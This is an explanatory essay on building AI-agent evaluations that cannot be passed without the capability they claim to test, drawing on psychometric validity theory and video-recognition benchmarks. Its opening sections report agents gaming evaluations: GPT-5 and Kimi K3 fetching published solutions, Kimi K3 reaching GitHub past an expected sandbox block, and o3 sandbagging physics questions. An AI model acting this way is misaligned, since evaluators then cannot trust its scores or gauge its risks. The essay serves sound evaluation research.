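# Designing agent evaluations that cannot be passed without the capability they claim to test

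## What it means for a test to require a capability

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can work through a task over many steps with little human help. Companies, governments and outside evaluators test what agents can do by setting them tasks, and usually report the share that each agent passes. That share is evidence of an ability only if an agent without the ability would have failed. Agents can often pass in other ways, such as by looking up a published answer or submitting something that satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. Test designers trying to prevent this can borrow from psychology and education, where the problem is much older, and from research on video recognition.

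In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an example from its own test records. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions. To solve a challenge, the competitor has to break into software or search through files to find a secret string, called the "flag", and submit it. OpenAI's GPT-5 used its command line to download walkthroughs that other people had posted online, searched them for the letters that mark a flag, and submitted the one it found. The flag was correct, so the run counted as a solved challenge.

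GPT-5 may well be able to exploit vulnerable software, but it didn't need to in that run, so nobody learned whether it can. Newer models do much the same. In August 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* described a test by the startup Frontier Security, whose staff expected the setup to block outside access. By their account, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found that it could reach the code-hosting site GitHub, copied the benchmark's repository and searched the files for solutions.

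### The parts of an agent test

A task is one problem with defined inputs and a rule for success, and a benchmark is a collection of tasks. A scaffold is the prompts, tools and feedback loops that turn a model into an agent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the scaffold from the evaluation harness, the infrastructure that hosts the run, tracks what happens and scores the result. The agent acts inside a sandbox, a computing environment that the evaluator has closed off, more or less completely, from the outside world.

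The grader turns the agent's output into a score. It may be code, another model or a person. The trace is the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results during one run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome. An agent can end its trace by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The pass rate is the share of tasks that the grader credits. The solve rate is the share that the grader credits and the agent completed by the intended route. GPT-5's borrowed flag raised its pass rate but not its solve rate.

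A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, and its users rely on the result when they decide on release or safeguards. In July 2026, two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's CAISI, jointly examined a model whose developer planned to publish its weights within days (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Such tests tend to be permissive on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute gives models open internet access and turns some safety filters off to see what they could do in the hands of someone planning a cyberattack. However, the internet access that lets a model work at full strength also lets it find walkthroughs.

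### A requirement with a threshold

A capability claim is the statement that someone uses a test score to support, for example that a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. A shortcut is any route to a passing score that does not use the capability named in the claim. With those two terms the requirement can take a fairly exact form. Let C be the capability and R the resources that the evaluator allows: tools, files, network access, time, computing budget and number of attempts. The test requires C, at a threshold ε that the evaluator states in advance, if for every agent that lacks C

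P(pass | agent lacks C, has resources R) ≤ ε.

The threshold ε is needed because an agent without C always has some chance of passing by luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing passes a quarter of the time, so ε cannot be lower than 0.25. For a flag of 32 random hexadecimal digits, the chance of a lucky guess is about one in 3 × 10³⁸. The number of attempts belongs in R because repeated tries make a lucky pass more likely. If an agent without C has a 5% chance of succeeding on each try, and one success in ten independent tries counts as a pass, its chance of passing is about 40%.

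An evaluator cannot run every agent that lacks C, but can list other ways to pass the test (guessing, remembering the answer from training, finding it online, reading it from a file left in the sandbox, tampering with the grader) and try each of them with agents that plainly lack the skill. For example, a script that searches the web and submits anything shaped like a flag has no hacking ability, so if it passes, the test does not require hacking ability. If all the listed routes fail, the evaluator has learned that these routes, with these resources, succeed less often than ε. The finding does not cover routes that nobody thought of. The claim "This test cannot be passed without C" is therefore always limited to the routes and resources tried, and a reader should ask for a list of both.

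The bound also changes as agents improve. In the Cybench records, CAISI found successful online flag searches by GPT-5 and its predecessor o3, but none by nine other models, most of them older or weaker. An evaluator who had checked the test with only those nine could reasonably have called the online route harmless. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that evaluators have to maintain validity, and recommends a fresh audit whenever the tasks, agents, harness or grader change.

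The definition does not depend on whether the agent broke a rule, though the literature is divided on this point. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), which found cheating attempts by every model it examined, counts an action as cheating when it falls outside the task's scope or the rules forbid it. Hamin and Edelman, in their overview of CAISI's findings, say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice. AISI's definition suits a study of how models behave, but it is too narrow for judging a score. As Shao and colleagues point out, an agent can search, cache results and read files in full compliance with the rules and still make the score meaningless. Writing "do not search for solutions" in the instructions does not help much either. Some agents will obey, but searching remains possible, so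 a pass depends on the agent's restraint as well as its skill.

Whether a test requires the claimed capability depends on how the claim is worded. CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit a known software vulnerability, and on some tasks the grader checks only whether the target server has stopped responding. CAISI describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to send a request built to trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent a continuous stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The pass is good evidence that GPT-4o can knock a poorly defended server offline, but no evidence that it can write an exploit for that vulnerability.

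### Necessity and sufficiency

So far the concern has been necessity, meaning that an agent cannot pass without C. A good test also needs sufficiency, meaning that an agent with C does pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, require both in their criterion of task validity: an agent should be able to solve the task if and only if it has the target capability. They add a second criterion, outcome validity, under which the grader should report success if and only if the agent completed the task. A leaked answer breaks task validity, while software checks too weak to catch a wrong repair break outcome validity, even if the evaluator hides every answer perfectly.

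Failures of sufficiency are common and easy to overlook, because a failed task suggests a weak agent. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the official solution. A task in another benchmark asked for a script without specifying where to save it, but the grader checked only one location. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a leading model scores zero over many attempts, the task is probably broken. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the records of an airline customer-service benchmark and found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had lowered leading agents' measured performance by nearly 50%, on a metric that requires success in all five trials.

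Suppose that one model in ten has the capability, and that 80% of capable models and 5% of incapable ones pass a given task. A pass then raises the probability that a model is capable from 10% to 64%. If a shortcut lets 40% of the incapable models pass, a pass raises it only to 18%. How much a failure lowers the probability depends on sufficiency, meaning whether having the capability is enough to pass. With the original figures, a failure lowers it to about 2%. If defects in the task cut the capable models' pass rate to 30%, a failure lowers it only to about 8%.

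Fixing one condition can undermine the other. CAISI had allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, because agents needed to install the packages that the tasks depend on. That access also let o3 download newer versions of the code in which the bug was already fixed. Blocking internet access alone would prevent this, but it would also leave competent agents unable to run the software they are supposed to repair.

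### The same problem in psychology and machine learning

Psychologists faced this problem when testing traits that nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out the idea of construct validity. A construct is an attribute that the tester supposes people to have, such as proneness to anxiety, and the question is which constructs account for the differences in people's scores. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that predicts how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. The investigator works out what each explanation predicts, looks for results that would rule one of them out, and reports a degree of validity rather than simply calling the test valid. Cronbach and Meehl add that if coaching raises pupils' test scores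 without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) supplies the vocabulary closest to the agent case. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. It includes "construct-irrelevant easiness", as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test, and "construct-irrelevant difficulty", as when weak readers lose marks on a history exam despite knowing the history. GPT-5 with a walkthrough is an example of easiness, and the script with the unstated file location is an example of difficulty. Messick also describes construct underrepresentation, in which the test is too narrow. Even if a hacking challenge requires the agent to exploit a flaw in one small program, passing it is weak evidence for a claim about attacks on a company's whole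 network.

Real attackers use search engines, so it is fair to object to calling the walkthrough a shortcut. Messick saw that such disputes have no general answer. He wrote that skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers had adopted as a goal. Similarly, search is part of the ability to break into systems with whatever is publicly known, so a test of that broad ability should allow it. The narrower ability to find flaws that nobody has described does not include search, because there is nothing to look up. A reader misinterprets the score when the evaluator allowed search to test the broad ability and the reader takes the result as evidence of the narrow one.

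Many developers of AI benchmarks don't define what they are trying to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all, and a little under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

In machine learning, passing a test without the capability it is meant to measure is usually called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates it with a story the researchers heard by word of mouth, which is anecdote rather than data. Rats appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which they can barely see, but they were actually smelling the paint. The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. For example,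 an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them fails when the cow is on a beach. This definition is too narrow for agents. Looking up answers works wherever someone has posted them and may well be useful on the job, so it counts as a shortcut only because the evaluation claims to test a different capability.

### Which way the error runs

In a dangerous-capability test, a shortcut makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so a developer may delay a release or build safeguards against a skill the model does not have. The lasting harm is that the test stops working as a warning. Once models without the skill pass, a later model that has it gets the same result, so the people watching the score see no change when the skill appears. By then, they may also have learned to dismiss passes.

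Other tests are meant to show that an agent is safe, for instance that it will not deceive its users. Passing such a test through a shortcut gives false assurance. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same outcome as one that never considered it. An agent that behaves well because it has recognised the test would also pass.

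Broken tasks lower scores, and so does sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite a trace in which o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer incorrectly. In a dangerous-capability test, an artificially low score understates the danger. This is usually a worse mistake than overstating it, because a developer may then release the model without the safeguards it needs. In a test where passing means the model is safe, a broken task only causes a false alarm.

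This asymmetry should temper a rule that Geirhos and colleagues adapt from animal psychology, which is never to credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would adequately explain the result. The rule is sound for a researcher tempted to announce a breakthrough. But if someone deciding whether a model can help with a cyberattack finds that a pass could have come from a shortcut, they have reason to close the shortcut and run the test again, because the finding is not evidence that the model lacks the skill.

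Video recognition is a useful precedent. Researchers found that a single still frame was enough to solve much of what they had been calling action recognition, and they then developed ways to measure this flaw and build better tests. The comparison is limited because a video model receives a fixed clip, while an agent can look for more information and can change the files, the servers and occasionally the grader that its score depends on.

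## Recognising actions from a single frame

Action recognition is the task of naming what someone is doing in a short video clip. During the 2010s, researchers compared their systems on a handful of public datasets of labelled clips. One of the smaller ones, HMDB51, has 6,766 clips from films and YouTube in 51 categories. *Co-segmentation Inspired Attention Module for Video-based Computer Vision Tasks* (2021) sorts these categories into five types, ranging from facial actions to whole-body movements. In *UCF101*, Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012) introduced a dataset of over 13,000 clips from user-uploaded videos in 101 classes. They called it the most challenging action dataset of its time, and their baseline method labelled only 44.5% of clips correctly. They attributed the difficulty to the number of classes, the number of clips and the uncontrolled filming, but none of these makes a clip's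 label depend on how anyone moves.

Kinetics, from DeepMind, was much larger. The first version had 400 classes, such as abseiling and air drumming, and *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017) lists them all with their clip counts. In *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset*, Carreira, Noland and colleagues (2019) extended it to 700 classes and about 650,000 ten-second clips. They wrote that the project aimed to provide data for training and exploring networks that model human actions.

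The dataset designers guarded against one shortcut, in which a model scores by recognising footage it has already seen. *Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods* (2016) describes three recommended splits of UCF101 that keep each group of clips entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. In Kinetics, each clip in a class comes from a different YouTube video. Such rules make this shortcut harder, but a model can still score by recognising the type of place in a clip.

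Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, recall that a pool in the picture was enough to identify "diving" from one frame. A piano identifies "playing piano" in the same way. Whether one frame is enough depends on the list of labels as much as on the pictures. Two of UCF101's five groups of classes are sports and musical instruments, and many of those classes have a distinctive setting or object. If only one class in a dataset has a piano in it, a model that detects pianos gets that class right. The model would have to watch the hands if the dataset also had classes for tuning and dusting a piano.

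Researchers nevertheless used these datasets to judge how well models understood motion. Motion is the obvious difference between a video and a photograph, so most new systems included some way of processing it, and their designers usually cited overall accuracy as evidence that it worked. Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) objected in *What Makes a Video a Video* that overall accuracy cannot show whether a model has captured motion, or whether recognising the actions in the clips requires it.

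### What motion added to C3D

Huang and colleagues tested C3D, then a standard video model. C3D is a convolutional network, which finds patterns by sliding small learned filters over its input. Its filters span several consecutive frames as well as a patch of the picture. Given intact 16-frame clips, C3D named the action correctly 79% of the time on UCF101 and 47% on Kinetics.

The simplest way to remove motion from a video is to copy one frame 16 times. The trained model's accuracy on these still clips fell to 54% on UCF101 and 31% on Kinetics. By that measure, motion contributed 25 points of accuracy on UCF101 and about 15 on Kinetics.

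Huang and colleagues did not accept those figures, because copying a frame has two other effects. C3D had trained only on real video, so a frozen clip was unfamiliar input, and a model can fail on unfamiliar input whatever information it contains. The chosen frame may also miss the moment that identifies the action. For example, one ice-skating clip shows an empty scene in the middle.

To deal with the unfamiliar input, they trained a generator, a second network that turns one frame into a 16-frame clip. The clip had to produce activations inside C3D close to those that the original video produced, but it did not have to reproduce the missing frames. The generator was given no class labels, and at test time it received only the single frame. It might add plausible movement around a person's arms, but it had no information about how that person had actually moved, so any accuracy it restored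 could not have come from the motion in the original video.

To deal with the missing key frame, they added a frame selector. It ran each candidate frame through the generator and C3D, and kept the one that C3D classified with the most confidence. The highest confidence score doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so the selector could search the whole clip without learning the sequence of events.

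The generator recovered about 16 points on UCF101 and 6 on Kinetics, and the selector recovered about 4 more on each. With both, C3D came within 6 points of its full score on UCF101 and within 5 on Kinetics, using one real frame. The difference was under one point for about 40% of the UCF101 classes and 35% of the Kinetics classes, so C3D did about as well as usual on those classes without any motion from the clip. C3D depended on motion least for walking with a dog and playing paintball, and most for push-ups and juggling.

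The researchers also gave a selector the correct label and let it choose any frame that led C3D to that label. A single frame chosen this way beat the full video, by 11 points on Kinetics. This result is less dramatic than it looks, because the selector succeeds if any one of many frames happens to produce the right label. It benefits from repeated attempts in the same way as an agent with ten tries. The researchers could see nothing distinctive in the frames it picked.

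C3D gained at most the remaining 6 and 5 points from motion, since a better generator or selector might have recovered more. A better model might gain more from motion, because C3D got more than half of the Kinetics clips wrong even with the video intact and may have ignored movement that another model would have used. It is more certain that a solver with no access to a clip's motion can reach about 73% on UCF101 and 42% on Kinetics.

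Motion appeared to account for nearly a third of C3D's accuracy on UCF101 in the crude experiment, but for at most 8% in the careful one. Removing information often impairs the solver in other ways too, and an evaluator who overlooks this will overestimate what the benchmark requires. This mistake is easy to make with agents. If an evaluator deletes a file that the instructions still mention, the agent may use its whole budget looking for it, and its failure is then no evidence that the task requires the file. A pass after the information has been completely removed is much more informative than a failure.

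### Stronger solvers without access to order

Whether a benchmark requires frame order depends on how well the best solver can do without it. C3D given a frozen clip was far from the best. In 2022, two groups tried to build stronger solvers that don't use order for a newer kind of test, in which a model answers questions about a video or finds the video that matches a description.

Buch and colleagues called theirs the atemporal probe. It relies on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The probe samples some frames from the video in random order, and CLIP turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. A small network then reads the vectors together with the question, without any information about the frames' positions, and picks one:

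{x₁, …, xₙ} → xᵢ

The probe passes on only the vector it chooses, and the answer is the option whose text vector is closest to it. CLIP stays fixed, so the probe can learn only which frame to choose.

On MSR-VTT-MC, where a model picks the right caption for a video from five, the probe scored 93.2% using one frame chosen from 16. The best earlier video model scored 92.1%. CLIP with a single frame scored 84.8%, and comparing it only with the earlier model would suggest that the rest of the video was worth about seven points. On How2QA, a set of questions about instructional videos, the probe scored 65.1%, the best earlier model 60.9% and CLIP with one frame 50.1%. Counting questions in How2QA often needed just one frame with enough of the items in view.

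NExT-QA was designed to test causal and temporal understanding. The probe scored 49.2% on it, against 50.4% for HGA, a video model that Buch and colleagues had supplied with the same CLIP vectors. The probe did slightly better than HGA on causal questions and about five points worse on temporal ones. The group then used several copies of the probe to find the questions that could not be answered from a single frame. On that subset the probe fell to 20.2%, no better than guessing among five options. This drop was partly inevitable, given how they had chosen the questions. HGA's result is more informative. Even without the CLIP vectors, it still got 44.1% of them right, so the subset does not simply consist of broken or impossible questions.

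Even when the probe fails, the question may be answerable without knowing the order of the frames. The answer could depend on two frames seen in either order, or on a detail that CLIP cannot make out.

In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022) trained a model on one random frame per video, then tested it on 12 or 32 frames at once with nothing to mark their order. The model could combine evidence from the whole video but could not tell which frames came first. On DiDeMo, a collection of videos with written descriptions, it ranked the right video first for 53.9% of the descriptions. The strongest earlier system in their comparison, which had trained on 64 frames per video, did so for 42.8%.

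Lei and colleagues found that the gap between training on one frame and training on several depended on how much the model had already learned from captioned images and videos. Without this pretraining, their one-frame model trailed a four-frame version by 6.1 points on one retrieval test, but after pretraining on 17 million examples the gap had largely closed. Single-frame training had done much worse in earlier work, but this was due more to poor pretraining than to the tests requiring several frames. The one-frame model still did much worse when movement mattered, on a retrieval task the group built from Something-Something, a dataset of hand movements with objects. When the descriptions named only the movement, it ranked a correct video first 42.0% of the time, against 77.0% for the four-frame version.

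### The same flaw in tests of video-language models

By 2025 the usual systems were large language models that also accept video frames, and most of the benchmarks were new. In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran two sizes of the open model LLaVA-OneVision on nine of these benchmarks, first with the frames in order and then shuffled. They report that both models kept over 82% of their accuracy on all nine. On MVBench, a broad test built from 20 kinds of video task, both kept at least 96%. On LongVideoBench both did slightly better with the frames shuffled. Shuffling hurt most on TVBench, whose designers had tried to exclude such shortcuts, but the models still kept 84% and 83% of their accuracy.

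Ratios like these understate the effect of shuffling because they include correct guesses, which shuffling doesn't affect. The smaller model scored 45.3% on TVBench, so it must have scored about 38% with shuffled frames. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, puts chance on TVBench at 31.5%. The model was therefore about 14 points above chance with the frames in order and about 6 with them shuffled, so it lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Correcting for chance makes little difference on MVBench, where shuffling lowered the model's score by less than one point.

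Ahn and colleagues suspected that models answer from knowledge of how events usually go. They gave three commercial models videos of several events, with a description of each event, and asked for the order. In one dataset, GPT-4o got the full order right for 40.8% of the videos as filmed and for 2.1% after the researchers rearranged the events. It gave the same answer both times for 80% of the videos it got right at first and wrong afterwards. Across all three models and two datasets, this share ranged from 78% to 93%. In one example, GPT-4o gave the usual order for building a campfire even when the burnt ashes came first.

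The models failed on the rearranged videos, which cannot be solved by knowing about campfires, so they were poor at following order. On the original footage, they had received credit for an order they could have guessed, so a test made only of ordinary footage would have hidden this weakness.

In *TEMPCORE*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested whether it matters which frames a model sees. They used an image-text model to rank each video's frames by relevance to the question and its correct answer. Eight video-language models then answered each question twice, once with the 32 most relevant frames and once with the 32 least relevant. The models also answered with a plain grey image instead of the video. On six benchmarks, 20% to 37% of the questions were answered correctly from the grey image by at least half of the models. The share of questions that needed the video and were also sensitive to the choice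 of frames was only 5.5% on MVBench and 31.0% on MLVU, which uses long videos.

Ok and Lee describe this sensitivity as necessary but not sufficient for temporal reasoning. Even "necessary" seems too strong for short clips. Their selection procedure takes one frame from every second of the video before taking another from any of them, and the average MVBench clip lasts 18 seconds. At that length, the 32 "least relevant" frames still cover the whole event. A question about what happened first could therefore depend entirely on order and still show no sensitivity, so the 5.5% probably reflects the method as much as MVBench. The figures for long videos are more trustworthy because the two selections can show different parts of the video.

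### Separating text, pictures and order

Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, split scores into parts by giving models the video in stages. Sixteen open-weight models answered 600 questions from Video-MME, a general test of video understanding, under four conditions: a black screen, one frame repeated, the sampled frames in random order, and the original video. The black-screen score shows what a model gets from guessing and from the wording of the questions. The later steps add a picture, then a variety of pictures, then their order. Three of the sixteen models show the range (percentage of questions correct, where guessing gives about 25%):

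| Model | Black screen | One frame | Shuffled frames | Original video | Gain from order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35.1 | 44.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.7 | 48.2 | 62.5 | 70.3 | +7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.7 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 51.4 | −0.8 |

The largest gain from frame order was 7.8 points, and most models gained less than 3.5. With 600 questions, a difference of a point or two could easily be noise.

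On some kinds of question, a model can get a very large share of its score from the text alone. LLaVA-Video-7B answered 86% of MVBench's scene-transition questions correctly when shown a black screen instead of the video. Lee checked whether the model was just favouring the most common answer letter. The correct letters were less evenly distributed for questions about changes of state, yet the model answered only 28% of those correctly without the video. Lee concludes that the wording of the scene-transition questions reveals the answer.

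The one-frame condition has the same two defects that Huang and colleagues found in 2018. A repeated frame may be unfamiliar input, and nobody chose it for its content. Some of the apparent gain from varied frames (18.5 points for LLaVA-Video-7B) may therefore come just from including the one frame that mattered. Comparing shuffled with original video avoids the second defect because both contain the same frames.

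Lee gives two explanations for the small gain from order. The first is that no current architecture uses order at the experiment's frame rate, and that the temporal questions require the information models fail to extract. Later in the paper, Lee attributes the small gain to the benchmark and writes that the claim concerns the benchmark's quality, not the models' capability. The results from the four conditions cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the gain would be zero either if the questions did not need order or if the models could not use it. The models also saw only one frame every four seconds, which is too few to show the order of quick events. Lee tested some models at up to 24 frames a second, but only to compare the original video with a black screen.

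Rahman's results on TVBench and TempCompass suggest that the models are not the main problem. TempCompass is a set of short clips with questions about five aspects of time. Shuffling the frames lowered the scores of the two sizes of Qwen3-VL by an average of 15 points. The drop was 37 points on questions about how something changes and 1 point on questions about which action is taking place. The larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had gained nothing from frame order on Video-MME. It can evidently use order when a question requires it, so Video-MME's questions or Lee's sparse sampling must be the main reason it gained nothing there. Other model families may differ.

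The breakdown by aspect also shows that "temporal" is too loose a label for a capability claim. Models answered about half of the action questions correctly when the frames were blank, compared with 29% by chance. On questions about speed, showing several frames instead of one raised accuracy by 11 points, but shuffling those frames lowered it by at most 5. Only the questions about change, order and, to a lesser degree, direction gave much evidence that a model had followed a sequence.

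Rahman also found that one removal test left a clue in place. The single-frame condition used the first frame of the clip, which tends to show the answer when the question is which event came first. This makes the questions look less dependent on the video than they are, the opposite of the error in the frozen-clip experiment. Shuffling the frames removes the clue. On the order questions, Molmo2, another open model, scored 29 points higher with the intact clip than with the single frame, and 33 points higher than with the shuffled frames.

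Even when a question requires knowing the order of the frames, a model may not get that order from the pictures. Video-language models also receive position codes, numbers that mark where each frame belongs in the sequence. Rahman played clips backwards but left the position codes in forward order. When asked which way something was moving, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the backward direction, which the pictures showed, 65% of the time. Molmo2-8B gave the forward direction 67% of the time, although it was never shown the clip running forwards. When the codes matched the backward order of the pictures, Molmo2 usually reported the backward motion correctly, so the codes alone had changed its answer.

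Ordinary footage never contains this conflict, and Rahman does not present the experiment as an estimate of how often models fail in normal use. All the models tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters. But the two families had similar scores on TempCompass and gained about the same amount from seeing the full video, and neither result indicated that one family followed the pictures and the other followed the numbers attached to them.

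## Video tests rebuilt so that order matters

Writing labels that leave out the object is one way to stop a model from recognising "playing piano" by the piano alone. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, wrote 174 such labels, including "moving something from left to right" and "dropping something into something".

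The Something-Something dataset has 108,499 clips, each two to six seconds long. Researchers normally label footage after collecting it, but here paid online workers received the label first, then chose an object and filmed themselves acting it out. The designers estimate that the 1,133 workers used at least a few thousand different objects, so recognising a shoe or a cup gives a model little help with the label. Each worker's clips all went into the same split, so a model can't gain by recognising a worker's kitchen table either.

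Goyal and colleagues expected models to "cheat" anyway, by combining the type of object with indirect cues such as hand position or camera shake. They therefore grouped similar-looking actions and encouraged contributors to film several actions from a group with the same object. Some groups include a pretended action. For example, a contributor puts a cup behind a box in one clip, and in another makes the same movement without leaving the cup there. To tell the clips apart, a model has to track the cup as well as the hand, though a single late frame might be enough to show where the cup ended up.

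The first results suggest that still pictures remained useful. On ten hand-picked easy classes, a network that averaged the features of all the frames, and so ignored their order, labelled 45% of clips correctly. The best network, which also processed motion, reached 55%. On 40 classes the figures were 21% and 36%, so still pictures helped less when the classes included more similar actions. These networks were weak by later standards, and they differed in more than their access to motion. But five years later, Lei and colleagues also found that their one-frame model fell far behind on Something-Something when descriptions named only the movement.

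### Forty-eight dives in similar pools

Filming every class in the same surroundings also makes still pictures less useful. *RESOUND* (Li, Li and Vasconcelos, 2018) uses competitive diving for its dataset, Diving48. Every clip shows a board, a pool and spectators, and the divers look much alike. The 48 classes are standard dives, each defined by its take-off, somersaults, twists and body position in flight. Two classes may differ only in the number of somersaults.

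The 18,404 clips come from recordings of major competitions. Before each dive, the broadcast shows a board naming it, and online workers transcribed these boards to label the clips. Other workers marked where each dive began and ended.

Li, Li and Vasconcelos found that features from still images gave much less advantage over guessing on Diving48 than on UCF101 or Kinetics. C3D, the network that Huang and colleagues had studied, scored 11.5% on Diving48 with 8-frame clips and 27.6% with 64-frame clips. Li, Li and Vasconcelos took this as evidence that following a dive through time helps to classify it. But longer clips also contain more pictures, so the improvement cannot be attributed to order alone. Some dives differ only in whether the diver is tucked or piked, which one well-timed frame could show. A network using a few ordinary frames and no motion input reached 16.8%, against about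 2% for guessing.

The labels were a bigger problem. According to *Temporal Query Networks for Fine-grained Video Understanding* (2021), 43.5% of the training clips and 35.8% of the test clips in the first release had the wrong label. A model that recognised every dive correctly would have scored only about 64%. The curators released a corrected version in October 2020, more than two years after the first. Earlier results became hard to interpret, because a large network might have scored well by fitting the errors. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (2021) left the earlier published scores out of its comparison and reran one rival model instead.

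Correcting the labels did not remove the static cues. In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues trained and tested two networks on shuffled clips, so unfamiliarity with scrambled video could not explain a drop in accuracy. Both networks kept much of their normal accuracy on Diving48 and Kinetics but lost more on the second version of Something-Something. Kowal and colleagues conclude that Something-Something is the better test of whether a model captures change over time. A shuffled clip still shows every position the diver passed through, so their result does not mean that one frame is enough for Diving48.

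*Recur, Attend or Convolve?* (2021) describes covering the divers with boxes, so that only the surroundings are visible, to find out how much the background contributes. A model could still learn something about the dive from the boxes, because a box fitted to the diver in every frame moves down with the diver and changes shape as the body folds and stretches.

The way Li, Li and Vasconcelos split the clips may also have helped models. To avoid favouring particular events, they put clips from every competition in both the training and test sets. The recordings include replays from other angles, so a model could see the same dive in both sets. Something-Something keeps each contributor's videos in one split, which is safer.

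### Classes that people could not name out of order

In *Only Time Can Tell* (2019), Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues showed people clips from the existing datasets Kinetics and Something-Something with the frames in random order. They looked for classes that people could no longer identify.

People can follow events in time, so when they do equally well on shuffled clips of a class, that class probably doesn't require order. Testing with a network instead of people would have been cheaper, but a network that loses little accuracy under shuffling may just be ignoring order, the same ambiguity as in Lee's results on Video-MME.

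Sevilla-Lara and colleagues shuffled the frames because cutting a clip to one frame can also remove the most informative frame, a problem Huang and colleagues had encountered. Shuffling keeps every frame, but people see false motion when unrelated frames follow one another in the same place. To prevent this, the researchers showed successive frames alternately on the left and right of the screen, with the other half black, so that the clip looked like a slide show.

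Viewers chose from lists of 5 to 15 related actions, because nobody can keep hundreds of class names in mind. For a cooking clip, all the options were kinds of cooking. This made the test stricter in one respect, since recognising a kitchen did not help.

For each class, different people judged between 15 and 30 clips. A class qualified if viewers named more than 70% of the intact clips correctly and their accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points under shuffling. For Something-Something the required fall was 60 points, because the drops there had a different distribution. The researchers also added classes that viewers had often mistaken for another, so that confusable pairs such as opening and closing would both be included. The resulting Temporal Dataset has 50 classes and 35,045 clips.

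Of its 50 classes, 32 came from the 400 in Kinetics and 18 from the 174 in Something-Something. That is only about one in ten of the Something-Something classes, although that dataset's designers had tried to make all of them depend on the action. People could not identify all of the other 156 after shuffling. Some will have fallen short of the required 60-point drop, and others may have had unclear names to begin with. More would have qualified under the 40-point rule used for Kinetics. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues don't count the classes that people could still identify, saying only that there were "many".

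The human test was also rather coarse. With 15 clips per class, one answer changes a class's accuracy by almost seven points, so a class near the threshold could be included or left out by luck. One class, lifting one end of an object and letting it drop, appears in both the published list of classes that need order and the comparison list of classes that don't.

Sevilla-Lara and colleagues used networks to check their selection, comparing accuracy on the 50 temporal classes with accuracy on 50 classes where shuffling had hardly affected people. Networks that process several frames together gained 3.6 to 5.2 points on the temporal classes. A network that looks at frames one at a time gained 8.7 points when its input was optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. These gains suggest motion is more useful on the temporal classes.

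But the same frame-by-frame network, given ordinary pictures, also did about one point better on the temporal classes than on the comparison classes. If the temporal classes required order, it should have done much worse on them. The comparison classes may have been harder for other reasons. The network may also have learned cues in still frames from its training clips, such as the kind of slope used for ski jumping, that people seeing the clips for the first time did not know to look for. Human failure on shuffled clips is therefore good evidence that a class is hard to recognise without order, but weaker evidence that a trained model needs order to label it correctly.

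### Pairs that share everything except the timing

A matched pair is two test items that differ only in the feature being tested and have different correct answers. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 sets of this kind. In one example, a girl walking through a park gradually speeds up in one video and gradually slows down in the other.

Suppose that a model always answers yes when asked whether the girl speeds up. It is right about one video and wrong about the other, so ordinary accuracy credits it with 50%. A score that requires both answers to be right gives it zero. Answering at random helps only a little. If the model says yes with probability p whichever video it sees, its chance of getting both right is

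p(1 − p) ≤ ¼.

TimeBlind also asks the opposite question, whether the girl slows down, and gives credit only if all four answers are right. A model that guessed each answer independently at random would get all four right one time in sixteen, or about 6.3%.

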